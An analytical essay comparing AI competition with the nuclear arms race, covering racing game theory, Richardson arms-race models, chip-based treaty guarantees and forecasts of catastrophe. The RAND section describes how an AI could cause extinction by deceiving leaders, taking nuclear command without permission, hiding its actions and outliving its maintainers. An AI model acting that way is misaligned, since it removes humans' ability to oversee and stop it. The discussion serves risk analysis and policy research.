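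Rendall and his co-authors reply that the plan assumes China would not attack before the United States finished. Washington would then have to intimidate China into accepting its rules or disarm it with acceptable losses. They also doubt that an American government that had just won the race would use its lead for safety, and they fear that it could become a dictatorship itself.

Their "triple risk" consists of losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of the AI. Arms races have always carried the first two risks. The third is new and could harm even the winner. A state that speeds up to avoid losing the race increases the other two risks, because it alarms its rivals and leaves less time for safety work.

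Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show why states might race anyway, and then change its payoffs. Each pair of numbers gives the first state's payoff, then the second's, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | As supporters of racing see it | After Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the first state races | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
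| Both race | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The original payoffs make this a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race because a race makes several catastrophes more likely, including nuclear war. They count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or does comparable harm.

They also see less to gain from racing alone, because they doubt that a narrow lead in AI would let a state dominate the others. The leader would still have to manufacture weapons, and a rival can steal its models. On a common five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are thought to be at level two or three, and only level five would keep out the most capable states. Stealing models is a much safer way for a lagging state to catch up than going to war.

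With the new payoffs, if a state's rival holds back, the state gets 3 whether or not it races, so racing is no longer clearly better. But if the rival races, the state still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so even a slight suspicion that the rival will race would favour racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recognise this problem, and answer that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race, and that inspections and penalties could make cheating less attractive.

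Their case is stronger if the race has not really begun. In 2025 they pointed out that governments had invested little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries and that companies published many of their best models. In 2026, Rendall and his co-authors still found no clear sign in China's public behaviour that it was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also noted that Washington had allowed the sale of some powerful Nvidia chips to China, which a government would be unlikely to do if it thought its survival depended on the outcome. This evidence cannot rule out a secret programme, but it suggests that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

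### Could a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues for a quicker and more open transition to AGI in her essay for the RAND and Perry World House collection. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what rivals have built or intend to do with it, and that such a transition would shorten this period. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

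A hypothetical example shows the appeal of her argument. If the uncertain period carried a 3 per cent chance of war each year, the total risk would be about 60 per cent over 30 years, but about 14 per cent over five. A faster race would therefore be safer unless it raised the yearly risk more than fivefold, to about 17 per cent.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, because it could simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new weapon and warn leaders about consequences they had missed. If several governments used similar simulations, they might at least agree on which moves were dangerous. This depends on governments being able to observe one another's progress, for example through published test results and the size of data centres. She acknowledges that a state hoping for a temporary advantage, perhaps China, might prefer secrecy.

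Her argument deals with wars that start from misunderstanding. Openness helps less with the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when both sides know the facts. If B could see that A was about to gain a decisive advantage, q would rise and an attack would look better to B. A faster race would also give the two states less time to negotiate and B less time to protect its weapons.

In the same collection, Brundage rejects the idea that moving faster is safer. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners, and that the consequences will grow as AI moves into national security. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so racing could shorten it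 very little.

### Guarantees that AI will not undermine a deterrent

A believable guarantee would address the commitment problem. In *Part III* of a study of controls built into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explore how states might provide one. Each chip would carry a secure processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block certain work. Ideally, the rival states would design the processor together, so that neither had to trust the other's version.

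They describe two kinds of guarantee. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any state from getting too far ahead in AI. It could take several forms, each with weaknesses.

| Form of guarantee | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| A cap on the computing power, data or size of a model | Better algorithms would keep producing more capable systems within the cap |
| A cap on what a model can do | Tests would have to be impossible to cheat, and a state with more chips could run more copies |
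| Shared access to the leading models | Enforcing it through the chips would probably require a trusted third party |
| A veto over rivals' chips or largest training runs | A veto limited to dangerous work would be hard to design |
| One international project for all frontier AI | States would have to give up their national programmes |
| A limit on the size of armed forces | Owners could convert civilian drones, and AI might add military strength without new equipment |

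A sovereignty guarantee would let a state go as far ahead as it liked, as long as it did not threaten other states' security. The state might promise not to build technologies that undermine nuclear deterrents, such as advanced missile defences. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows that rivals can make such a promise about a known technology. But a superintelligence might find a way to disarm a rival that nobody had thought to ban. To rule that out, inspectors would have to monitor almost all of a country's research.

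Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer sovereignty guarantees, because these would require them to give up much less than a balance of power would. A lagging state has good reason to refuse such guarantees. By the time it discovered an unforeseen threat, its rival might be so far ahead that the lagging state had little left to bargain with. It would do better to demand a balance of power early, while its nuclear weapons and economy still gave it influence.

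A promise enforced by controls built into chips could be harder to break than an ordinary treaty. If every major state had to approve changes to the rules, a leading state that wanted to abandon them would have to make new chips without the controls. That would take time, so its rivals could react before the balance of power shifted. States would still have to watch for tampering, because one that secretly defeated the controls could gain the advantage they were meant to prevent. If inspectors tested one chip in 1,000, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. Aarne and Petrie call both kinds of guarantee speculative.

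Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND and Perry World House collection, propose a more limited arrangement in which the leading states and companies would form a cartel to make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, perhaps through special hardware or digital marks that others could check. This could help a rival judge whether a new data centre was part of a weapons programme, though it would not limit how capable AI became.

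Rendall and his co-authors favour sharing safety research, which could begin without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it would also be in danger if the Soviet Union lost control of a bomb. Each country has a similar interest in preventing the other from losing control of a superintelligent system. But shared research would do little to reassure a state that feared a deliberate attempt to disarm it.

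## Whether the two races speed each other up

The two races speed each other up only if AI competition leads states to build more nuclear weapons than they otherwise would, and nuclear competition leads them to build more AI. A government has a reason to build more nuclear weapons, for example, if it expects a rival's AI to cancel its own nuclear deterrent. Most research deals with AI's effect on nuclear forces, and much less research covers the effect of nuclear competition on AI.

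### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist who also pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, devised the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. If x and y are the arms levels of two countries, they change at the rates

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

For the first country, k measures how strongly it reacts to the other's weapons, a measures how much the cost of its own weapons holds it back, and g stands for hostility that would exist whatever the other side had built. The letters l, b and h do the same for the second country. If ab is larger than kl, restraint outweighs fear and both countries' arsenals level off. If kl is larger, the countries keep provoking each other and their arsenals grow without limit.

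Richardson tested the model on military spending before the First World War. PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson*, a blog post from a peace research institute in Oslo, mentions some evidence that such equations describe Indian and Pakistani spending well. Whether they fit the Cold War is more disputed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group, rejects the idea that American actions drove the Soviet build-up, and found "virtually no empirical evidence" that rivals reciprocate American restraint. Another weakness of the model is that its governments react automatically, so a leader who foresees a ruinous race cannot choose to stay out of it.

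Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, add a time lag, because governments need time to gather intelligence, hold debates and build factories. They find that a race which would otherwise settle becomes unstable if the lag exceeds

τ = π × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4D)] ÷ 4D

where D is ab − kl. If a and b are 0.2, k and l are 0.1 and time is in years, the limit is about 5.2 years. With a longer lag, arms levels swing up and down in ever larger cycles.

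Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond some reaction time, peace is impossible even if both sides want it. That goes too far, because their equations describe the size of arsenals, not decisions to go to war. Much of the instability also comes from their assumption that a country reacts late to its own costs. Even if the two countries ignored each other, a lag of more than about 7.9 years would set off the swings.

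### A model with two races

The same equations can describe two kinds of weapon instead of two countries. The version below is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers. N is the rivals' combined effort on nuclear weapons, and A is their combined effort on AI:

dN/dt = αA − βN + g

dA/dt = γN − δA + h

Here α is how much AI competition adds to nuclear building, and γ is how much nuclear competition adds to AI building. Costs hold the two efforts back at the rates β and δ. Everything else that pushes them up, from ageing missiles to company profits, goes into g and h. Growth runs away only if αγ exceeds βδ. If αγ is smaller, the two efforts settle at

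N = (δg + αh) ÷ (βδ − αγ)

A = (βh + γg) ÷ (βδ − αγ)

The table sets β and δ at 0.2, and g and h at 1.

| Link between the races | α | γ | Nuclear effort settles at | AI effort settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| AI adds to nuclear building only | 0.1 | 0 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Each adds to the other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Each adds more to the other | 0.15 | 0.15 | 20 | 20 |
| Each adds still more | 0.25 | 0.25 | No limit | No limit |

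A moderate link in both directions doubles both efforts without starting an endless spiral. People who deny such a spiral may therefore be right and still underestimate the link. The effect rises steeply near the limit. Increasing α and γ from 0.1 to 0.15 doubles both efforts again.

A runaway would be hard to recognise early, because effort can also grow for years in linked races that eventually level off. If two separate races, each at an effort level of 5, became linked at a strength of 0.1, they would take about seven years to get halfway to their limit of 10.

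The AI race could also slow the nuclear one. AI-guided conventional weapons might let a state rely less on nuclear ones, or the state might spend money on drones and data centres instead of missiles. With α at −0.1 and γ at 0.1, nuclear effort would fall from 5 to 2 and AI effort would rise to 6.

### How nuclear competition could add to AI

Nuclear competition leads to AI most directly through the modernisation of nuclear command. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, the Pentagon's plan for an AI-assisted command network has five priorities, one of which is to connect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to the network. A government that replaces its nuclear communications because it fears Russia or China may therefore buy AI along with them.

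How much AI it buys is unclear. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide investment in the wider version of this plan and measure its progress. Until the Pentagon can do that, outsiders have little chance of working out how much of the spending comes from nuclear needs.

Fear of a disarming strike could add to the demand for AI. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argued in 2019 that frightened states would take more risks with automation, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. This would spread AI into more nuclear forces but would not necessarily make AI more capable, because a command centre can adapt software that a company has already developed for other customers.

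The same is true of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and its laboratories have since relied on computer simulation to check that the warheads still work. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at the other two weapons laboratories, Livermore and Sandia. During the Cold War, weapons work paid for many of the world's fastest computers. Today private companies build much larger computing centres than the laboratories own, and the laboratories use models that those companies would have built anyway.

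Nuclear history has a more visible influence on how American officials talk about AI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, a plan to use AI for scientific research at the national laboratories, compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

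This language is weak evidence that nuclear competition causes AI spending. Officials could call for a new Manhattan Project even if no state were adding warheads, because the phrase evokes a fast and successful government programme. Those who use it rarely mention that American scientists began work on the bomb because they feared Germany would get one first, and that Germany never came close. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing the Americans to superintelligence. If he is right, the memory of the nuclear race could help to start an AI race with China when China was not already racing.

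γ is probably small for frontier AI, because companies would pursue it even without a nuclear rivalry. It may be larger for military AI, because nuclear forces need better warning and communications systems and have the money to buy them.

### The reasons governments give for nuclear weapons

In the main public documents explaining their nuclear decisions, governments give reasons other than AI competition. If that competition were already enlarging nuclear arsenals, they might name it there.

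| State and document | Reasons for its nuclear forces | What it does with AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 nuclear review | Deterring aggression, reassuring allies and achieving American aims if deterrence fails; Russia and China as two major nuclear rivals | Promises to keep a human in the loop |
| Russia, 2020 nuclear doctrine | Missile defences, medium-range missiles, precision and hypersonic weapons, attack drones, weapons in space | Does not list AI as a danger |
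| China, 2025 arms control white paper | The smallest force that its security requires | Promises human control over weapons systems |

Putin did not mention AI as a reason for Russia's newest weapons either. When he presented the Sarmat, the Burevestnik and the Poseidon in March 2018, he described them as an answer to American missile defences.

AI may have had an influence even where governments don't mention it. They keep their targeting studies and many of their motives secret, and a concern about AI can be part of a broader concern. For example, a planner who worries about precision weapons is also worrying about the sensors and software that find targets for them. Russian military writers feared that the United States would learn to find mobile launchers, although Russia's official list of dangers does not mention the software that might do it. Better evidence of AI's influence would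 be an internal study or budget request that called for more launchers because AI had made the existing ones easier to find.

The timing also counts against a strong effect so far. Investment in frontier AI rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By then, Russia's new weapons and China's silo fields were public, and the American modernisation programme had begun under Barack Obama, as the National Institute for Public Policy notes. China also added fewer warheads in 2025 than in an average year since 2023, while AI continued to improve.

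A government that ordered a submarine today because of AI might wait more than ten years for it. If AI is changing nuclear plans, the first signs should appear in new orders and in decisions about how many warheads to load on existing missiles, well before the number of submarines changes.

### One rivalry behind both races

The simplest alternative explanation is that political rivalry drives both races. The United States and China distrust each other over Taiwan, trade and military influence in Asia, and each would have reasons to buy missiles and AI even if neither race affected the other.

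In the model, rivalry that drives both races can easily look like mutual reinforcement. If α and γ are zero but rivalry raises both g and h from 1 to 2, nuclear and AI effort each settle at 10, the same level as when each race added to the other. We therefore can't tell which explanation is right just from seeing both efforts rise. The two explanations do imply different results when something changes in only one of the races.

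| Change from the starting point | If the races are linked: nuclear, AI | If one rivalry drives both: nuclear, AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| An AI breakthrough adds 1 to h | 13.3, 16.7 | 10, 15 |
| A nuclear agreement takes 1 from g | 3.3, 6.7 | 5, 10 |

A nuclear agreement would also slow AI if the two races speed each other up, but not if a single rivalry drives both. In the second case, slowing AI would take either its own agreement or better political relations. The Rome Declaration's proposal to restrain the two races together could make sense in either case, but progress on one would help with the other only in the first.

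Smaller wars may also drive both races. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Armies can try out AI in these wars and learn from each other's results, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange such knowledge. Kempkey and colleagues think smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition, but they don't estimate by how much. The war in Ukraine has affected the nuclear race too. Russia cited Western support for Ukraine when it suspended its participation in New START in 2023.

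Political rivalry explains frontier AI less well. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington research group CEPA, points out that the leading companies seek profit and do not build weapons, so revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. If relations between Washington and Beijing improved, American firms would still compete with one another for profit, and much of the race would remain.

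The two races could also share a cause and still affect each other. Political hostility might start both, and governments could then build some extra missiles because they fear AI tracking, and adopt some extra AI as they modernise their nuclear forces. Weapons can also worsen hostility, so a government's purchases may add to the rivalry that seems to explain them. The evidence so far fits a common rivalry with a small link better than a strong feedback loop between the races, mainly because the large nuclear programmes came first and AI companies have many other reasons to expand.

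### Is AI competition an arms race?

Some specialists object to the comparison because they do not think there is an AI arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a co-author of *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, applies a definition the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under that definition, two or more states must be increasing their military spending abnormally fast because they are competing with each other, not because of pressures at home. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and arms race growth at more than 10 per cent, sometimes as much as 25.

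Scharre argues that AI falls far short of an arms race. One outside estimate put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition", in which the armed forces that learn to use the technology best gain the advantage. He also objects that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and expects its civilian uses to matter more in the long run.

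Total spending is a poor way to detect a race in a technology that is still a small part of the budget. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in a year, its $700 billion budget would have grown by only 0.7 per cent. To raise the budget's growth from 5 to 10 per cent on its own, AI spending would have had to rise by $35 billion, seven times its estimated total for 2020. Armed forces could compete intensely over AI for years before Wallace's test detected it.

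The test also gives awkward results for nuclear weapons. If it were applied to warheads instead of budgets, China would meet the growth requirement, since its estimated stockpile grew by about 15 per cent a year from 2023 to the start of 2026. But Wallace requires at least two states, and the American stockpile did not grow in 2025. Critics dispute the term "arms race" even for the Cold War. In an older essay reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), the writer accepts that Washington and Moscow saw each other as their main enemy and followed each other's weapons closely, but denies that this made their rivalry an arms race.

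Military AI can qualify as an arms race if the term requires only that rivals arm because of each other, with no minimum for spending, although it is difficult to prove that one state's purchase caused another's. Hatz finds a similar division in the research on nuclear analogies. Scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because the technology has so many uses, but they accept that there may be one in military applications. Some prefer the term "technology race". Hatz also reviews a model by Stafford and others that combines the security dilemma with a race for patents. In this model, competition is particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, and spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

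A race to build better weapons may be less dangerous than a race to build more of them. In his 1958 essay *Arms Races*, Samuel Huntington suggested that a qualitative race might be "a most desirable form of competition" between the United States and the Soviet Union. He reasoned that each new technology gives the rivals a fresh start, while a race in numbers strains their budgets until one side looks for a way out, perhaps through war. His argument applies to military AI as long as rivals can copy each advance. It applies less well to superintelligence, because people fear that the winner of that race would never let the others catch up.

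Many American officials speak of a "race" regardless of how much is being spent. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as predicting that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins". He added that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully follow human intentions. A rival that hears this may speed up even if the Pentagon's AI budget is small.

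Scharre also rejects the term "arms race" partly because he shares the fear that belief in a race will lead armed forces to skip tests. He thinks they could also compete in speed until battles move too fast for people to control. His example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, but fear of losing a race would give armed forces another reason to cut tests short.

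## Comparing the two races as sources of catastrophe

The two races could be equally dangerous even if neither affected the other. The Rome Declaration makes this claim but offers no way to compare them. Forecasters have come closest to a common measure by estimating both dangers using the same definition of catastrophe. Their estimates are informed guesses about events that have never happened.

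### Forecasts on a common scale

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. According to its *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the tournament ran from June to October and involved 80 experts from various fields and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made estimates, debated them in teams and could then revise them. The institute published the results in 2023.

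It asked about two outcomes. A catastrophe would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity, or some 800 million people, within five years. Extinction would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the median estimates of each outcome by 2100, with nuclear experts answering for nuclear weapons and AI experts for AI. The AI figures come from a later summary, *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*

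| Outcome by 2100 | Who answered | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Experts | 8% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 4% | 2% |
| Extinction | Experts | 0.55% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.074% | 0.4% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Experts thought AI was more likely to cause either, though by a much smaller margin for catastrophe. Only 13 nuclear experts answered, so replacing a few of them could have changed their median.

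Forecasters also seem to think a nuclear catastrophe is less likely than an AI catastrophe to end in extinction. Dividing the experts' chance of extinction by their chance of catastrophe gives about 7 per cent for nuclear catastrophes and 25 per cent for AI catastrophes. For superforecasters, the shares are about 2 and 20 per cent. These shares are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

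An earlier and much-quoted estimate put AI even further ahead, at 100 times the risk of nuclear war. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe between 2021 and 2120 at 10 per cent from AI and 0.1 per cent from nuclear war, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. These figures are one person's judgement, and Ord's definition includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. That raises the AI figure more than the nuclear one, because a superintelligent system might take power without killing everyone.

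The tournament's AI estimates are old, since forecasters made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The nuclear estimates date from the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, when some participants thought the danger was unusually high.

### A larger survey on nuclear war

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters. A sample of the American public gave 10 per cent. The typical expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on the survey.

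A war that kills 10 million people must be at least as likely as one that kills 800 million. The experts' answers fit this rule. Their estimate of 5 per cent over 20 years comes to about 0.26 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly, more than twice the yearly risk implied by the nuclear experts in the 2022 tournament. But the superforecasters' answers come to about 0.05 per cent a year in both studies, even though one threshold is 80 times the other. The two groups of superforecasters may have disagreed, or people may find it hard to tell such small probabilities apart. Either way, a difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point means little.

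The median participant thought a war between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it, and gave such an invasion a 25 per cent chance by 2030. Better detection of missile submarines would not change the median forecast. This is some evidence against the view that AI sensors are a leading cause of nuclear danger, although a minority could be worried without changing the median. Williams and her colleagues also did not ask about a navy that could find a rival's whole fleet.

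The experts expected more from the kind of fail-safe reviews NTI wants. Their median estimate was that reviews in all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 20 per cent, lowering their own forecast from 5 to 4 per cent. Superforecasters expected a 10 per cent cut. The survey included about as many experts from South Asia as from the United States, but very few from East Asia or Eastern Europe, so it provides little evidence of how Chinese and Russian specialists see the danger.

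Forecasts like these are hard to check. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack came, but an event with a 20 per cent chance does not happen four times out of five, so the experts may still have been right.

### Why experts and superforecasters disagree more about AI

The median expert in the tournament thought a nuclear catastrophe was twice as likely as the median superforecaster did, and an AI catastrophe about six times as likely. For extinction, the expert median was about seven or eight times as high for both dangers, though the difference in percentage points was much larger for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed less about the chance of nuclear conflict than about nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities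 blocked sunlight.

Nuclear forecasters had a shared history to argue from, even if they read it differently. Some started from one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years, depending on whether Hiroshima and Nagasaki count as one event. Others started from zero, because neither bombing came close to killing a tenth of humanity. Some of them used a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n years, its yearly chance is probably below

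3 ÷ n

When n is 77, the limit is about 3.9 per cent a year. That rules out very little, since a risk at that limit would make a catastrophe about 95 per cent likely by 2100. Forecasters therefore also had to judge how close the Cold War's false alarms and crises came to war, which at least gave the experts and superforecasters the same events to argue about.

AI has no comparable record. A forecaster has to decide whether a system that does not yet exist would try to harm people, whether it could, and whether anyone would stop it. According to a passage from the tournament report, quoted in a comment on the announcement, the forecasters most and least worried about AI were in surprisingly strong agreement on 45 shorter-term questions. They disagreed mostly about what will happen later, when AI becomes much more capable.

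The choice of experts may have widened the gap. According to another quoted passage, about 42 per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a leading threat. A commenter adds that about half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to take extreme scenarios seriously. This would affect their nuclear estimates too, and participants who gave high estimates for one danger generally did so for the others.

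The individual answers show that nobody knows much about these risks. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* pools the tournament's answers and converts them into yearly extinction risks.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimate (5th percentile) | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 83 million |
| Median | 1 in 78,000 | 1 in 7,800 |
| High estimate (95th percentile) | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 170 |

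The high estimate is about 490,000 times the low one for AI and about 5,800 times the low one for nuclear weapons. At the low end, nuclear weapons look more dangerous than AI, while at the median and the high end AI looks about ten times as dangerous.

The wording of a question can affect risk estimates more than the differences between the two dangers do. According to the comments, when the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a million, instead of a percentage, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but the discussion includes no test of this.

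The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 short-term questions settled by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated progress in AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to AI advances that later happened, while superforecasters had given them 9.7 per cent.

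This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low AI estimates, but not to adopt the experts' high ones. Faster progress brings dangerous systems closer, but it doesn't show that people would lose control of them. The tournament didn't settle the question either, because few participants changed their minds, even though the institute paid those who persuaded others.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

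In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND team made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician asked whether AI could kill everyone if it tried, rather than estimating a probability. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for one that would prove them wrong. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

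RAND considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025): a government could involve it in nuclear decisions, it could deceive leaders, or it could take control of nuclear command without permission.

The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach everyone. There are too few warheads to poison all the world's farmland with radiation. Fires in the places with the most fuel would still produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer calls such a war "cataclysmic" but expects some people would survive and could rebuild.

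This limits the harm AI could do by starting a nuclear war. An AI system can make nuclear war more likely, but a war it started would use the same weapons as one started by people, so the worst case would be much the same. The limit depends partly on how bad nuclear winter would be, and the tournament's forecasters disagreed strongly about that.

The other two scenarios were more worrying. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached. AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not rule this out. They also thought that secretly making a few hundred million tonnes of extremely powerful greenhouse gases would be a true extinction threat, though they were unsure what AI would add to such a plan.

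In every scenario, AI would need four things:

- the goal of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants or missile launchers
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died

The team concluded that none of this could happen by accident, but that someone might unintentionally build a system with all four abilities, in which case extinction would not require any human to want it.

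The study is better evidence about nuclear weapons than about AI, because physicists can estimate how much land 12,000 warheads could burn, but nobody can list every weapon that a system much cleverer than people might invent. The three scenarios could also combine. Nuclear strikes could kill the survivors of an epidemic, or a weakened population could die out in a later natural disaster. The study also sets a very high threshold, extinction, which a war that killed half of humanity would not meet.

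### Point by point

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| How they could kill | Blast, fire and radiation, as in 1945; famine through nuclear winter, known only from models | Engineered disease, sabotage or a loss of control, all conjectured at this scale |
| Speed | Hours for the attack, years for the famine | Unknown; harm could build up slowly or follow a sudden jump in ability |
| Who could cause a catastrophe | Nine governments | Governments and companies, and perhaps anyone with a copy of a dangerous model |
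| Recovery | Likely for some survivors, especially in the southern hemisphere | Possible after an accident or attack, but perhaps not after a loss of control |
| Without anyone intending it | Yes, after a false alarm | Perhaps, if a system develops harmful goals that its builders did not choose |

Unintended war is a familiar risk of the nuclear race. The 2022 forecast *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* rated an accident or a false alarm as the most likely cause of nuclear escalation, and put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35 per cent. Even in an unintended nuclear war, though, a government has built the weapons to cause destruction and keeps them ready. An AI company may not intend any destruction, which makes its product less alarming in ordinary use but could also make the company slower to notice a danger.

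The two technologies differ most in the good they do. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, McNamara (2024) credits nuclear weapons with the "grim advantage" of making superpowers more cautious. AI could improve medicine and clean energy, and poor countries could share in the benefits because AI is cheap to copy. Rendall and colleagues add that very capable AI could help monitor arms control agreements and reduce the misjudgements that lead to war.

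These benefits make AI harder to restrain. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses whatever protection they provide, but one that gives up advanced AI could lose new medicines and economic growth as well as military power. Vermeer rejects a complete halt to AI development for this reason, and recommends work on AI safety along with cuts in nuclear weapons. Cheap copying would spread AI's benefits, but it would also help a dangerous system spread.

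### Checking what a rival has

AI systems are harder to count than missiles, and Rendall and colleagues add that tests of their abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore look at the same systems and disagree about who was ahead.

Baker argued in 2023 that the problem of checking an AI treaty may be manageable. According to Hatz's summary, Baker thinks it could become no harder than the verification problems nuclear states have already solved, if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods early.

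Chips give off no radiation, however, so hidden ones are harder to detect than uranium. A trained model's files can also be released to the world, which has no equivalent in nuclear weapons. Once that happens, restricting the chips used to train the model would come too late, although restricting the chips needed to run it might still limit the damage.

A small amount of cheating could also matter more under an AI treaty than under a nuclear one. If a country with 4,000 warheads hid ten more, the balance of power would hardly change, but a single hidden copy of a dangerous AI model could make an agreement fail, because its owner could make as many further copies as its chips could run. An AI treaty might therefore need stricter checks than a nuclear one to give the same confidence, even though the checks would be less reliable.

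### The 2023 statement and its critics

The May 2023 statement by AI researchers and executives called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Even the tournament's lowest forecasts support this. The superforecasters gave a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people, which means at least 16 million expected deaths. They gave a 4 per cent chance for nuclear weapons, or at least 32 million expected deaths. Both figures would justify serious effort if the forecasts are anywhere near right.

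The CISAC article suggests that nuclear winter is a better comparison for AI than a sudden attack, because AI would disrupt many connected systems in ways that are complex and hard to predict. It gives examples that are already visible, including disinformation, political polarisation and fake images that make people doubt what is real.

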